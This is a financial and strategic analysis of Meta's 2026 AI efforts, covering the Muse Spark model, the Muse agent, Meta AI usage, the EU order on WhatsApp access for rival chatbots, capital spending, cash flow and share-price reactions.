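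The same shortage affects the competition for consumers. Businesses pay well for AI agents that work for hours at a time, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to move capacity away from consumers. Meta had no cloud or business customers to turn away in April, and its advertising business could already make money from consumers. Stratechery therefore thought Meta might face less competition for consumers than people had expected a few months earlier. It judged that Muse Spark was not state of the art but "in the game", which might be good enough for that market.

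The argument explains why investors could welcome Muse Spark while knowing that Anthropic had a much better model. But it had weakened by the summer. Meta began selling access to its models in July, so it too had paying customers competing for its chips, and Anthropic had found enough capacity to offer Fable 5 to the public.

Anthropic continued to limit access to the Mythos models themselves. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved the original Glasswing members to one called Specialized Access.

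## Whether Meta's apps can make up for a weaker model

Meta's apps can put an AI assistant in front of billions of people and get many of them to try it. There is much less evidence that the apps can keep people using an assistant that is worse than its competitors. Meta AI was available in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for two years before Muse Spark, but ChatGPT remained the leading chatbot. Use of Meta AI rose quickly once it had a better model.

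Muse Spark scored below the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so investors in April cared whether Meta's apps could win consumers anyway. EMARKETER's *Meta debuts Muse Spark to power AI across its apps* described Meta as positioning its models around usefulness and distribution instead of competing purely on benchmarks. Rao likewise counted the apps' huge user base among Meta's significant advantages.

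### From reach to revenue

Distribution is a company's ability to put a product in front of people through services they already use. It doesn't guarantee that people will use the product, come back to it or make the company money. Someone who taps the Meta AI button in WhatsApp once may count as a user that month but hasn't formed a habit and has probably earned Meta nothing.

The case for Meta's apps therefore depends on four claims:

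1. The apps reach about 3.5 billion people a day.
2. Placing Meta AI inside them gets people to try it.
3. People keep using it even though better assistants exist.
4. Their use earns Meta money through advertising, shopping or subscriptions.

The first claim is well supported. Meta (2025) reported 3.5 billion daily users across its apps in October 2025, and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives an average of 3.64 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Meta attributed a slight dip in early 2026 to internet outages in Iran and Russian restrictions on WhatsApp.

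The third claim is the most doubtful, because switching chatbots is easy. The best argument for the claim came just after the launch, in *Meta Strikes Back!* from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. Most people don't pay for a chatbot, so Meta mainly competes with the free versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which may be less capable than the paid versions and have usage limits. *Meta Strikes Back!* concluded that Meta needed only a model noticeably better than what its rivals gave away, not the best in the world.

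Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, went further on the company's July earnings call, saying she expected distribution to let Meta offer valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier" (Meta, 2026, transcript). But she added that a frontier model would open up new markets.

### How many people used Meta AI

Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users by October 2025, according to TipRanks' *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Because one figure is monthly and the other weekly, they don't show which assistant was ahead.

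However, the two numbers cover different periods. A billion monthly users is consistent with about 230 million weekly users, if each person opened Meta AI exactly once a month on a random day, or with a billion, if everyone used it every week.

People have to open ChatGPT's app or website, so they usually have a question in mind. But Meta AI shares WhatsApp's search bar, so someone looking for an old message can end up using it without planning to.

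Even a small change in how users are defined can affect the count. Around the start of October 2026, the Muse agent, which is separate from Meta AI, had more than 4 million weekly users, but only a little over 3 million of them had given it a prompt that week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

Meta published three figures for Meta AI before and after the launch, and each measured something different.

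| Date | What Meta reported about Meta AI |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 1 billion monthly users |
| 29 April 2026 | Double-digit percentage increase in sessions per user with Muse Spark |
| 29 July 2026 | 60 percent more daily users since Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark |

The April figure comes from the first-quarter earnings call, where Meta (2026) also said that Muse Spark already powered direct chats with Meta AI in its apps. Some users therefore had access to the model about two weeks before Meta announced the wider rollout on 12 May.

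A 60 percent increase in under four months is impressive, but Meta didn't give the starting number. An assistant that went from 100 million daily users to 160 million would be in a very different position from one that went from 400 million to 640 million. The figures also don't show whether people were asking Meta AI questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

Download rankings provide some evidence from outside the company. Shortly after the launch, Meta AI was the highest-ranked AI app in Apple's App Store. MBI Deep Dives found this more credible than benchmark scores, since Meta could have trained the model to do well on tests. At the end of April, Zuckerberg said the app had consistently been near the top of the app stores.

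But these rankings reflect recent downloads, not how many people use an app. ChatGPT was already on many phones, and its existing users had no reason to download it again. An app can also rank highly with relatively few downloads. The Muse agent reached second place in September with about 83,000 American iPhone downloads, according to Sunil (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*.

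### Two years without displacing ChatGPT

If distribution could make up for a weaker model, Meta AI should have overtaken ChatGPT before Muse Spark launched. In April 2024, Meta put the assistant into the search bars of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in the United States and a dozen other countries. EMARKETER's *Why Meta could be the dark horse in the generative AI war* estimated at the time that Meta AI would match ChatGPT if 43 percent of American Facebook users tried it at least once a month. Meta AI was free, while the best version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month.

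Many people tried Meta AI, which had a billion monthly users, but two years later analysts were still discussing how Meta might catch up with ChatGPT.

Competitors other than Meta were the main reason ChatGPT's growth slowed. MBI Deep Dives noted in April 2026 that the number of Americans using ChatGPT each month had been roughly flat for six months, and attributed this to competition from Google's Gemini 3.0 and later from Claude. Google has enormous distribution, but Anthropic has no social network, search engine or phone operating system on which to promote Claude. Claude's success suggests that people will seek out an assistant they consider better.

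Meta's defenders can argue that its apps had never had a good model to distribute. EMARKETER warned in 2024 that Meta AI would be only as good as its underlying model. In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that usage rose whenever Meta improved the model and that a true frontier model would be a "massive latent opportunity".

The figures since April support this reply. The number of people using Meta's apps each day grew by only about 3 percent between October 2025 and July 2026, so greater reach can explain little of a 60 percent rise in the assistant's daily users. The new model is the obvious explanation, but Meta redesigned the assistant at the same time and may also have promoted it more heavily, so the increase doesn't show exactly how much Muse Spark contributed.

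This reply is also a partial concession to the objection, because if usage depended on a better model, distribution wasn't making up for a weak one. The evidence fits a more modest claim, that a decent model is worth more to Meta than to a company without its audience. Muse Spark was behind the leading models the whole time Meta AI's usage grew by 60 percent, so the model evidently didn't have to be the best for usage to grow.

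Meta's success with other products is encouraging but may not carry over to Meta AI. Threads, its rival to X, had more than 500 million monthly users by July. It launched in 2023 and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and bring over the list of people they followed. A social network becomes more useful as friends join, but Meta can't rely on that effect to keep people using Meta AI, because a chatbot answers a question equally well whether or not one's friends use it.

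### How the assistant could earn money

Meta could profit from the assistant without putting a single advertisement in a chat. If someone asks Meta AI about hiking boots, Instagram could show that person boot advertisements the next day. MBI Deep Dives estimated how much this might be worth if Meta AI reached a billion daily users within three years, each asking 360 questions a year. It assumed that 20 percent of the questions would concern something the person might buy, and that 10 percent of those would lead to a sale worth $10 to $20 to Meta:

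**1 billion × 360 × 20% × 10% × $10 to $20 = $72 billion to $144 billion a year**

Meta's advertising revenue in 2025 was about $196 billion, so this would increase it by 37 to 73 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed conversion rate, the share of shopping questions that lead to a sale. If the rate were 1 percent instead of 10, the extra revenue would be $7 billion to $14 billion. MBI Deep Dives acknowledged that some of this revenue would come from sales that Meta's existing advertisements would have produced anyway.

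Private conversations could reduce the total further. People use Meta AI most on WhatsApp, where Meta introduced an incognito mode in the second quarter that hides conversations from the company. This may make people more comfortable asking about their health or finances, but Meta can't use those conversations to choose advertisements.

Even so, Meta starts from a much better position in advertising than OpenAI. Rao reported that the co-executive editor of The Information, a technology publication, argued that Meta's long success with internet advertising gave it an edge, especially over OpenAI, because OpenAI was relying on advertising for growth. Meta already has millions of advertisers, an auction that sets prices, and systems that predict which ad each person will respond to. OpenAI had to build much of this while also competing with Anthropic for business customers.

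OpenAI expected $102 billion of advertising revenue by 2030, a plan that implied 2.75 billion weekly users, according to reporting by The Information that MBI Deep Dives cites. That is $37 a year per weekly user. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $66 per daily user at an annual rate. To meet its projections, OpenAI would have to earn more than half as much per user as Meta and have more than three times as many users as ChatGPT had in October 2025. MBI Deep Dives was sceptical of the plan, especially the number of users.

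The comparison makes Meta look somewhat better than it is, because someone who opens an app every day sees more advertisements than someone who opens it once a week. Questions to a chatbot may also be more valuable to advertisers than time spent watching videos. If people continue to ask ChatGPT when they want to buy something, Meta won't earn anything from those questions, even with its better advertising system.

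Meta can also use language models to improve its advertising without anyone opening Meta AI. On the July call, Li said that early trials using such models to understand people's preferences had raised app event conversions (the actions advertisers want people to take in their apps) by 1 percent on Instagram. Meta had also begun using the Muse models to classify and summarise videos. This may be the safest way for Meta to profit from its audience, because people don't have to choose its assistant over a rival's.

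Subscriptions were a much smaller business. By July, Meta had launched Meta One, a paid package of extra tools and AI features for its apps. The revenue category that includes subscriptions and paid WhatsApp messages brought in $1 billion in the second quarter, less than 2 percent of the total.

### Customers the apps don't reach

Facebook and Instagram are poor places to sell coding tools, because a company choosing software for its programmers cares little whether they use Instagram. Zuckerberg admitted in July that serving such companies would require "a somewhat different muscle" from the one Meta had developed.

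Meta had to rely on other companies to reach programmers. It offered Muse Spark to American developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to models from many suppliers, and planned to add more partners and coding tools. Meta's 3.6 billion users give it no advantage on OpenRouter, where Muse Spark is one of many models.

Meta's apps give it access to small businesses that want to talk to their customers. By July, more than a million businesses were using its Business Agent each week to answer questions or complete sales, mostly on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta gave the example of Movida, a Brazilian car rental company that uses an agent to take bookings on WhatsApp. Over one month, Movida's daily bookings there were 44 percent higher than in the same period a year earlier, and the agent handled 85 percent of conversations without human help. Movida is a single success chosen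 by Meta, and its WhatsApp bookings might have grown anyway, but it shows a kind of business product for which Meta's apps are useful.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Distribution is also less valuable if regulators make Meta share it. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, began examining new terms for businesses on WhatsApp because it was concerned that they would keep out other companies' AI assistants and leave Meta AI as the only one. Meta then proposed to let rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, considered the fee too high for them to sustain, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

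On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported that Meta had five working days to comply, and that the Commission had last used such an urgent measure in 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual revenue, about $20 billion based on 2025 revenue. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a service for free that European businesses pay for.

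The Commission published its full decision in October, while the investigation was still open. It had rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission thought Meta's conduct risked irreparable harm to the market for AI assistants.

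Meta told investors that its distribution was a major advantage in AI, and told the Commission that competitors could manage without access to WhatsApp. Both claims could be true, since being in WhatsApp might help Meta AI without being essential to ChatGPT. But the more valuable WhatsApp is for distributing an assistant, the stronger the case for making Meta open it to competitors.

The order probably has a modest direct effect on Meta. It restores the earlier conditions, which let rival chatbots exchange messages with people through WhatsApp's business service. It doesn't give ChatGPT a place in the search bar next to Meta AI, and it doesn't apply outside Europe. ChatGPT had also become the leading chatbot mainly through its own app and website, so it needed WhatsApp less than a new competitor would.

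### The Muse agent as a later test

On 8 September Meta launched the Muse agent, which gave investors a better way to judge Meta's ability to sell AI to consumers. The agent can browse the web, send email, organise a calendar, plan trips, fill in forms and make payments, and it can keep working in the background. It is available through its own app and WhatsApp. At launch, Meta offered a free version and plans at $20 and $100 a month (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*).

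Downloads of the agent grew slowly for a few days and then very quickly. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated most of the download figures below. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the figure for 1 October, and *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the one for 18 October.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Figure |
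|---|---|---|
| 11 September | American iPhone downloads | 83,000 |
| About 1 October | Downloads | More than 5 million |
| About 1 October | Weekly users | More than 4 million |
| About 18 October | American downloads | 10.2 million |
| 21 October | People in the United States and Canada who had set it up | More than 10 million |

Meta's Muse agent passed ChatGPT and Claude in Apple's download rankings within two weeks of its launch, according to *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent* (Dina, 2026). It reached 10 million American downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done.

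Investors responded more strongly on 9 September than they had to Muse Spark. Meta's shares rose 6.5 percent, the same as on 8 April, but in April the whole market had risen sharply. This time, Moadel reported that a fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen 0.3 percent that morning. With a beta of 1.28, this would imply an abnormal return of nearly 7 percent, about twice the estimate for Muse Spark. Alphabet's shares fell 2 percent as investors considered the threat to Gemini.

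The larger jump came on 21 September, when the shares rose 11.4 percent to close at $741.25. That added about $190 billion to Meta's market value, roughly four times the estimated effect of Muse Spark. Meta had released nothing important that day. Investors were reacting to the download rankings and to Wells Fargo, which raised its price target that morning and wrote that Meta "now has a story to tell" about AI. JPMorgan also upgraded the shares that month. Investors seem to have valued evidence that people wanted a Meta AI product more than they valued the model in April.

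The gain didn't last. By late October the shares were below the $665 at which they had stood before the jump.

The agent's immediate contribution to revenue was tiny. Meta was on course for about $256 billion in revenue in 2026. The agent would need almost 11 million subscribers paying $20 a month to add 1 percent to that, which is about the total number of people who had set it up by 21 October. Wells Fargo saw potential in charging heavy users, who might choose the $100 plan. Meta expected its new AI businesses to start contributing revenue in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026).

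Shopping may be more promising. AlphaSense reports that more than a quarter of the agent's weekly users used it for shopping, and that the average purchase was over $200. Advertisers already pay Meta to bring them customers, and an agent that completes the purchase could bring in more customers.

But the agent needs permission from shops as well as customers. On 21 September, the day of the big share price rise, Amazon blocked the agent from its store and told users that unauthorised AI agents broke its rules. Meta could not prevent this, despite its billions of users. OpenAI had faced the same problem when Meta shut its assistant out of WhatsApp.

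The block didn't end shopping through the agent, since Meta reported its shopping figures a month later. Other sellers were friendlier. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, praised the agent at launch. Meta expects agents to rely increasingly on formal agreements with the sites they use, but a shop can refuse an agreement or ask for payment.

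### Whether the apps or the product drove its growth

The slow start suggests that Meta's apps were not the main cause of the agent's early growth. When Meta pushed people from Instagram to Threads in July 2023, 100 million signed up in five days. The Muse agent had 83,000 American iPhone downloads after about three days, though many millions of Americans used Meta's apps daily. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Threads launched in about 100 countries and was simpler to set up. But if a prompt inside Facebook or Instagram had been driving the growth, downloads would probably have jumped sharply right away.

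Instead, downloads accelerated over the following weeks, as they might if people were recommending the agent to one another or reading about it in the news. People may have come mainly through the separate app, since Sensor Tower counted 10.2 million American downloads at about the time Meta counted just over 10 million people who had set up the agent. If WhatsApp had brought in many people who never installed the app, accounts would probably have far outnumbered downloads. The evidence is weak, though, because some people download an app and never set it up.

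Meta also advertised the agent heavily. Sensor Tower estimated that the agent accounted for 23 percent of Meta's own advertising spending in September and 39 percent in the first weeks of October. Over the same period, the agent rose from 73rd to 21st among American brands by the number of advertisements people saw.

The timing suggests that advertising did more to sustain the growth than to start it. The agent had already overtaken ChatGPT in the download rankings by 21 September, before Meta's heaviest spending on advertising. But downloads rose from an average of about 220,000 a day until 1 October to about 300,000 a day over the next two and a half weeks, when Meta was advertising more. If many of those advertisements ran on Facebook and Instagram, Meta's apps contributed to the growth, though a competitor could have bought space there too.

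People also had to find the agent useful enough to return. Sensor Tower estimated that 30 percent of users in the United States were still using it a week after they started. Meta reported that roughly 2.5 million people used it on any given day, about a quarter of those who had set it up. That is a good start for a six-week-old product, but less than 0.1 percent of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

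The agent's success also doesn't prove that distribution can make up for a weaker model. The agent was a new kind of product, and it ran on Muse Spark, which was competitive by then. Version 1.3, which Meta released six days before the agent's launch, scored close to the best models at the time. Meta AI's first two years remain the better test of what the apps can do for a weak model.

Meta had a practical reason not to push the agent to all its users at once. Sending one more person to Threads costs very little, but an agent that works in the background uses computing power for as long as it runs. Meta planned to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient over the following year, partly by using smaller models and running tasks when its data centres were less busy. Until it does, each additional free user adds a significant cost, so Meta can't afford to take full advantage of its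 audience of billions.

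## Whether the launch justified Meta's AI spending

Muse Spark showed that Meta's expensive new team could build a competent model, but it gave little evidence that Meta would earn back the more than $100 billion it planned to spend in 2026. Three weeks after the launch, Meta raised its spending forecast and its shares fell nearly 9 percent in a day.

By December, Meta's advertising was growing fast enough to pay for much of the investment, but the company was spending more cash than its operations brought in and had raised more by selling bonds and shares. Its new AI products still contributed very little revenue.

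### Building a model and earning a return

Meta's AI spending will pay off only if people use products built on its models and the extra revenue exceeds the cost of the chips, buildings and electricity. A launch shows only that the model exists and roughly how good it is.

Evidence that Meta can build good models is still worth something to shareholders. If investors saw a 70 percent chance that Meta could build them, and a 50 percent chance that good models would repay the spending, the overall chance of success would be 35 percent. A launch that raised the first chance to 90 percent would lift the overall chance only to 45 percent, because it wouldn't change the odds that good models would repay the spending. Barclays took roughly this view in late April, when it said that Muse Spark made it more confident that Meta's investments would pay off later, according to Stocktwits (2026).

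Asked on the first-quarter earnings call what would show that Meta was on the way to a healthy return over the next one to two years, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". He said he was watching whether Meta was on track to build leading models and products (Gerut, 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*). He said Meta's formula had always been to reach billions of people first and make money from them later, and he didn't think the company had a very precise plan for how each product would grow from month to month.

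The formula is riskier with AI, because each new user adds to Meta's computing costs.

### The first-quarter results

Meta (2026) reported on 29 April that its first-quarter revenue rose 33 percent to $56.31 billion. Excluding exchange-rate changes, revenue rose 29 percent. Earnings were $10.44 a share, including a one-time tax benefit of $8.03 billion. Without that benefit, they would have been $7.31 a share, still about 10 percent more than analysts expected.

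In the table, the expected earnings come from Local 10's *Meta beats revenue expectations, boosts capital spending forecast for 2026* (2026) and the expected number of users from the Miami Herald. The other expectations come from Investing.com's *Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results* (2026).

| Measure | Meta's figure | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $56.31 billion | $55.52 billion |
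| Earnings per share without the tax benefit | $7.31 | $6.67 |
| Daily users in March | 3.56 billion | 3.62 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue forecast (midpoint) | $59.5 billion | $59.6 billion |
| 2026 capital spending forecast (midpoint) | $135 billion | $125.3 billion |

Meta released Muse Spark after the first quarter ended, so its first-quarter results couldn't show whether the model was earning anything. They did test whether the launch had made investors more willing to accept rising spending. Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, and investors reacted badly.

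The increase was probably harder to accept because Meta attributed it mostly to higher component prices, and less to extra data centre costs for future years. Paying more for the same components raises the revenue Meta needs without adding computing power, however good its models are.

In January, investors welcomed a much larger jump in planned spending, but it came with an unusually strong sales forecast. This time, Meta planned to spend about $10 billion more than investors expected and forecast no extra revenue for the next quarter.

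Meta's contractual commitments also extended well beyond 2026. They rose by $107 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat (2026), which is more than Meta's capital spending in all of 2025. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut that investors were "getting a little frustrated at the amount of cash they're burning".

### What the fall on 30 April erased

Meta's shares closed at $669.12 on 29 April, just before the results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta Tumbles 8% on $145 Billion CapEx Bombshell* (2026). They fell nearly 9 percent the next day, Fortune (2026) reported, which puts the close at about $609 to $612. Some reports give a fall of around 10 percent, but the shares recovered slightly before the close.

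| Date | Close | Change since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, the day before the launch | $575.05 | |
| 8 April, launch day | $612.42 | +6.5% |
| 29 April, before the results | $669.12 | +16.4% |
| 30 April, after the results | About $610 | About +6% |

The fall therefore erased what the shares had gained since launch day but left nearly all of the launch-day gain. About half of that day's rise came from the wider market, and three weeks of other news had affected the price since, so the remaining gain doesn't prove that investors still valued Muse Spark as highly as they had on 8 April.

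The loss on 30 April was roughly $150 billion, about three times the estimated effect of Muse Spark on launch day. It was also about 15 times the increase in planned spending for 2026, so investors must have expected higher spending in later years too, or lower returns on all of it.

Other news may have contributed. The number of daily users was lower than expected, and technology shares had fallen on 28 April after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and revenue.

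But shares in Alphabet and Amazon, which were also spending enormous sums on AI, rose in after-hours trading when the two companies reported results on the same evening as Meta. Gerut attributed this partly to AI-driven growth in their cloud businesses, which Meta lacked.

### How JPMorgan's analyst changed his mind

Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan recommended Meta's shares after the launch, withdrew the recommendation after the results and restored it in September. The figures below for July, late September and October come from three reports by the German news agency dpa-AFX: *JPMORGAN stuft Meta auf 'Neutral'* (2026), *JPMORGAN stuft Meta auf 'Overweight'* (2026) and a later report with the same title.

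| Date in 2026 | Rating | Price target | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Overweight | $825 | Muse Spark launch |
| 30 April | Neutral | $725 | First-quarter results |
| Early July | Neutral | $725 | No change |
| Before 10 September | Neutral | $640 | |
| 10 September | Overweight | $820 | Better models and the Muse agent |
| 24 September | Overweight | $920 | Good reception for the agent |
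| 22 October | Overweight | $940 | Third-quarter results |

According to Lapshin, Anmuth argued in his note after the launch that the cost of AI infrastructure shouldn't deter buyers of the stock, because Meta invested with discipline and could grow its revenue significantly in 2026. The first-quarter results confirmed the revenue growth but cast doubt on whether Meta was investing with discipline.

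When he downgraded the shares, Anmuth wrote that Meta had "a more challenging path to returns on heavy AI capex beyond advertising". He contrasted it with competitors that own cloud businesses. Google Cloud's backlog, the work that customers have ordered but not yet received, had nearly doubled in one quarter, and Amazon's had grown 50 percent.

He now expected Meta's capital spending to reach $202 billion in 2027. He forecast free cash flow of minus $4 billion in 2026 and minus $24 billion in 2027, according to the Miami Herald. Before the launch, analysts had expected slightly positive free cash flow for 2026.

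In the same note, Anmuth still called Muse Spark the first step towards Meta's goal of pushing the frontier. He accepted that the team could build models but doubted that Meta could earn enough from them, so the launch did not stop him from withdrawing his recommendation.

Despite the downgrade, the new target was about 19 percent above the share price after the fall, though only 8 percent above the price before the results.

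By September, Anmuth thought Meta's AI lab had essentially met its goal of reaching the frontier within a year and that Muse Spark 1.3 could compete with the Claude and GPT models, according to ZeroLive's *JPMorgan upgrades Meta on AI models and agents*. He also saw strong early demand for the Muse agent, which reached third place in Apple's US App Store on its second day. Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Upgraded at JPMorgan as Muse Highlights Better AI Position* (2026) quotes him calling Meta's distribution "a significant competitive advantage".

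His forecasts for spending and cash had become much worse in the meantime. The September figures come from the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *前沿模型及AI智能体打开上涨空间* (2026).

| Forecast | 30 April (neutral) | 10 September (overweight) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in 2027 | $202 billion | $243 billion |
| Capital spending in 2028 | | $284 billion |
| Free cash flow in 2027 | −$24 billion | −$65 billion to −$70 billion |

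Anmuth recommended the shares again because he could now see how Meta might earn money outside advertising, through commissions and subscriptions from its agent and fees from developers who use its models. His forecasts, though, included no revenue from new AI products. This may be sensible caution, and it leaves room for revenue to exceed his forecasts, but it also means the upgrade depended on income he wasn't yet willing to estimate.

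Some of his evidence was limited because the agent was two days old. Muse Spark 1.3's standing against its competitors also fell within weeks, when Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

### What $135 billion would have to earn

A rough calculation shows how much Meta needs to earn from one year's investment. It uses $135 billion, the midpoint of the April forecast, and assumes that the equipment and buildings last six years on average, losing value evenly, and that shareholders want a 10 percent annual return.

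**$135 billion ÷ 6 + 10% × $135 billion = $22.5 billion + $13.5 billion = $36 billion a year**

The $36 billion is about 14 percent of the roughly $256 billion in revenue Meta was on course for in 2026. It has to be left over after electricity, staff and other running costs, and it has to be money Meta would not have earned without the investment. Tax would raise the requirement.

The calculation slightly overstates the cost in later years, because less money remains tied up as the equipment ages. If Meta paid off the $135 billion in six equal annual instalments at 10 percent interest, each would be about $31 billion.

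The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Average life | Yearly loss of value | 10 percent return | Total | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $33.8 billion | $13.5 billion | $47.3 billion | 18% |
| 6 years | $22.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $36.0 billion | 14% |
| 8 years | $16.9 billion | $13.5 billion | $30.4 billion | 12% |

Buildings can last for decades, but AI chips may become uncompetitive much sooner. Just before the April results, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta was keeping some servers in use for longer, according to Investing.com. That lowers the yearly cost, but Meta was doing it because a memory chip shortage had left it without enough servers, so it isn't good evidence that old chips will still be valuable in the late 2020s.

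Meta uses much of its computing power, which would be useful even if the company had no chatbot, to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show users. Muse Spark therefore doesn't have to earn the whole $36 billion, but its launch also provided little evidence about the return on the rest of the investment.

Each year of spending also raises the amount Meta needs to earn. On the same assumptions, the $243 billion that Anmuth expected Meta to spend in 2027 would need to earn another $65 billion a year, bringing the total for the two years of spending to roughly $100 billion a year, or nearly two-fifths of Meta's 2026 revenue. This helps explain why a $10 billion increase in one year's spending forecast could reduce Meta's value by $150 billion.

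### New sources of income

Meta has begun to address the objection that it can earn money from AI only through advertising. In July it started charging developers for access to its models through the Meta Model API. Later it added subscriptions for Muse Code and the Muse agent.

Any revenue from developers and subscribers has so far been tiny. It should appear in the non-advertising revenue of Meta's apps, which also includes paid WhatsApp messages. This was $0.9 billion in the first quarter and about $1.1 billion in the third, based on figures in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Even if AI products accounted for the whole increase, they would be adding less than $1 billion a year.

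Nothing in Meta's accounts yet supports the more hopeful forecasts, but it is too early to call the launch a failure. By the end of September, developers had been able to buy access for less than three months, the agent had been out for three weeks, and Meta didn't expect revenue from its new AI businesses until 2027.

Developer access could grow quickly if Meta's models improve. Anmuth expected better models and very competitive prices to attract more use. But low prices limit how much Meta earns from each customer, and its most capable models had lost their price advantage by November.

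According to reports in the summer, Meta might sell spare computing capacity, which would bring it closer to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google. Meta could rent out chips even if few people wanted its own models, so it could recover some of its spending if it had built too much. That may reassure shareholders worried about waste more than another good benchmark score would.

Meta had little computing capacity to spare. It planned to use its capacity as fully as possible in 2026 and 2027 and expected more flexibility from 2028, according to 金融界. It was also renting capacity from CoreWeave under multiyear contracts.

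Renting out spare chips might also fail to protect Meta when it most needed the income. If demand for AI was disappointing, other companies would have spare chips too, and rents would fall.

### Spending and results by December

Capital spending rose sharply after the first quarter, while operating cash flow hardly changed. The table combines figures from Meta's results, Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), and S&P Global (2026). Second-quarter revenue and operating cash flow are 杨's nine-month totals minus the other two quarters.

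| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $56.3 billion | $60.8 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating profit | $22.9 billion | About $19 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Cash from operations | $32.2 billion | $31.9 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital spending | $19.8 billion | $31.1 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $12.4 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |

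Meta's second-quarter expenses rose 55 percent from a year earlier and were 8 percent higher than analysts expected, according to S&P Global, which pointed to the company's accelerating spending on AI infrastructure and computing capacity. Operating profit was nearly 13 percent below expectations, although sales at Meta's apps were slightly above them.

A $9.89 billion charge for an August settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health reduced Meta's third-quarter operating profit, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without the charge, operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, up 11 percent from a year earlier.

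"Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said in Meta's third-quarter results (2026). The advertising figures partly support this claim. Advertising revenue rose 26 percent to $63.1 billion, as Meta showed 10 percent more advertisements and charged 14 percent more for each. Susan Li, the finance chief, attributed part of the increase to AI, which had improved recommendations and kept people in the apps longer.

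But higher costs absorbed much of the new revenue. Meta's revenue was $13.4 billion higher than in the third quarter of 2025, while its operating profit rose by only $2.3 billion, even excluding the legal charge. At that rate, profit would grow by about $9 billion over a year, less than the $13.5 billion return assumed above on the 2026 investment alone.

This comparison is a little harsh, because some of the equipment Meta bought in 2026 was probably not yet in use. But Meta had also not yet recorded most of that equipment's cost as an expense. In the first quarter, it recorded $6.0 billion of depreciation and amortisation, the charge that spreads the cost of long-lived assets over their useful lives. Spread over six years, the 2026 investment alone would nearly double that quarterly charge.

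In October, Meta again raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year, making the range $135 billion to $145 billion. It had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter. If operations brought in about $33 billion again, full-year free cash flow would be between minus $5 billion and minus $15 billion. Meta expected much higher revenue in the fourth quarter, which could reduce the deficit. Anmuth's April forecast of minus $4 billion now looks reasonable, and the small surplus that analysts expected before the launch looks unlikely.

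Meta therefore needed outside money. By early November it had sold $15 billion of bonds and arranged a share sale that it expected to raise about $28.7 billion, according to *JPMorgan Just Added Meta Platforms to Its Analyst Focus List* (Duprey, 2026). The new shares would reduce existing shareholders' stake by a little under 2 percent. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta had spent $12.8 billion buying back its own shares.

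Meta also planned to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise cash while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Meta also had to cover legal costs from the cash that funded its AI spending. The settlement with the states will cost it about $18 billion over a decade, and on the day of the third-quarter results a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta planned to appeal the order.

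### The share price from May to December

The shares fell during the summer, jumped after Meta launched its agent in September, and had lost most of that gain by November.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | About $610 | Higher spending forecast |
| 30 July | $586 | Day after the second-quarter results |
| August | About $545 | Low point of the month |
| 9 September | $654 | Day after the Muse agent's launch |
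| Late September | About $778 | Peak after the agent's rise in the download rankings |
| 26 October | $635 | Five days after the third-quarter results |
| 6 November | $610 | Last close before JPMorgan's new recommendation |
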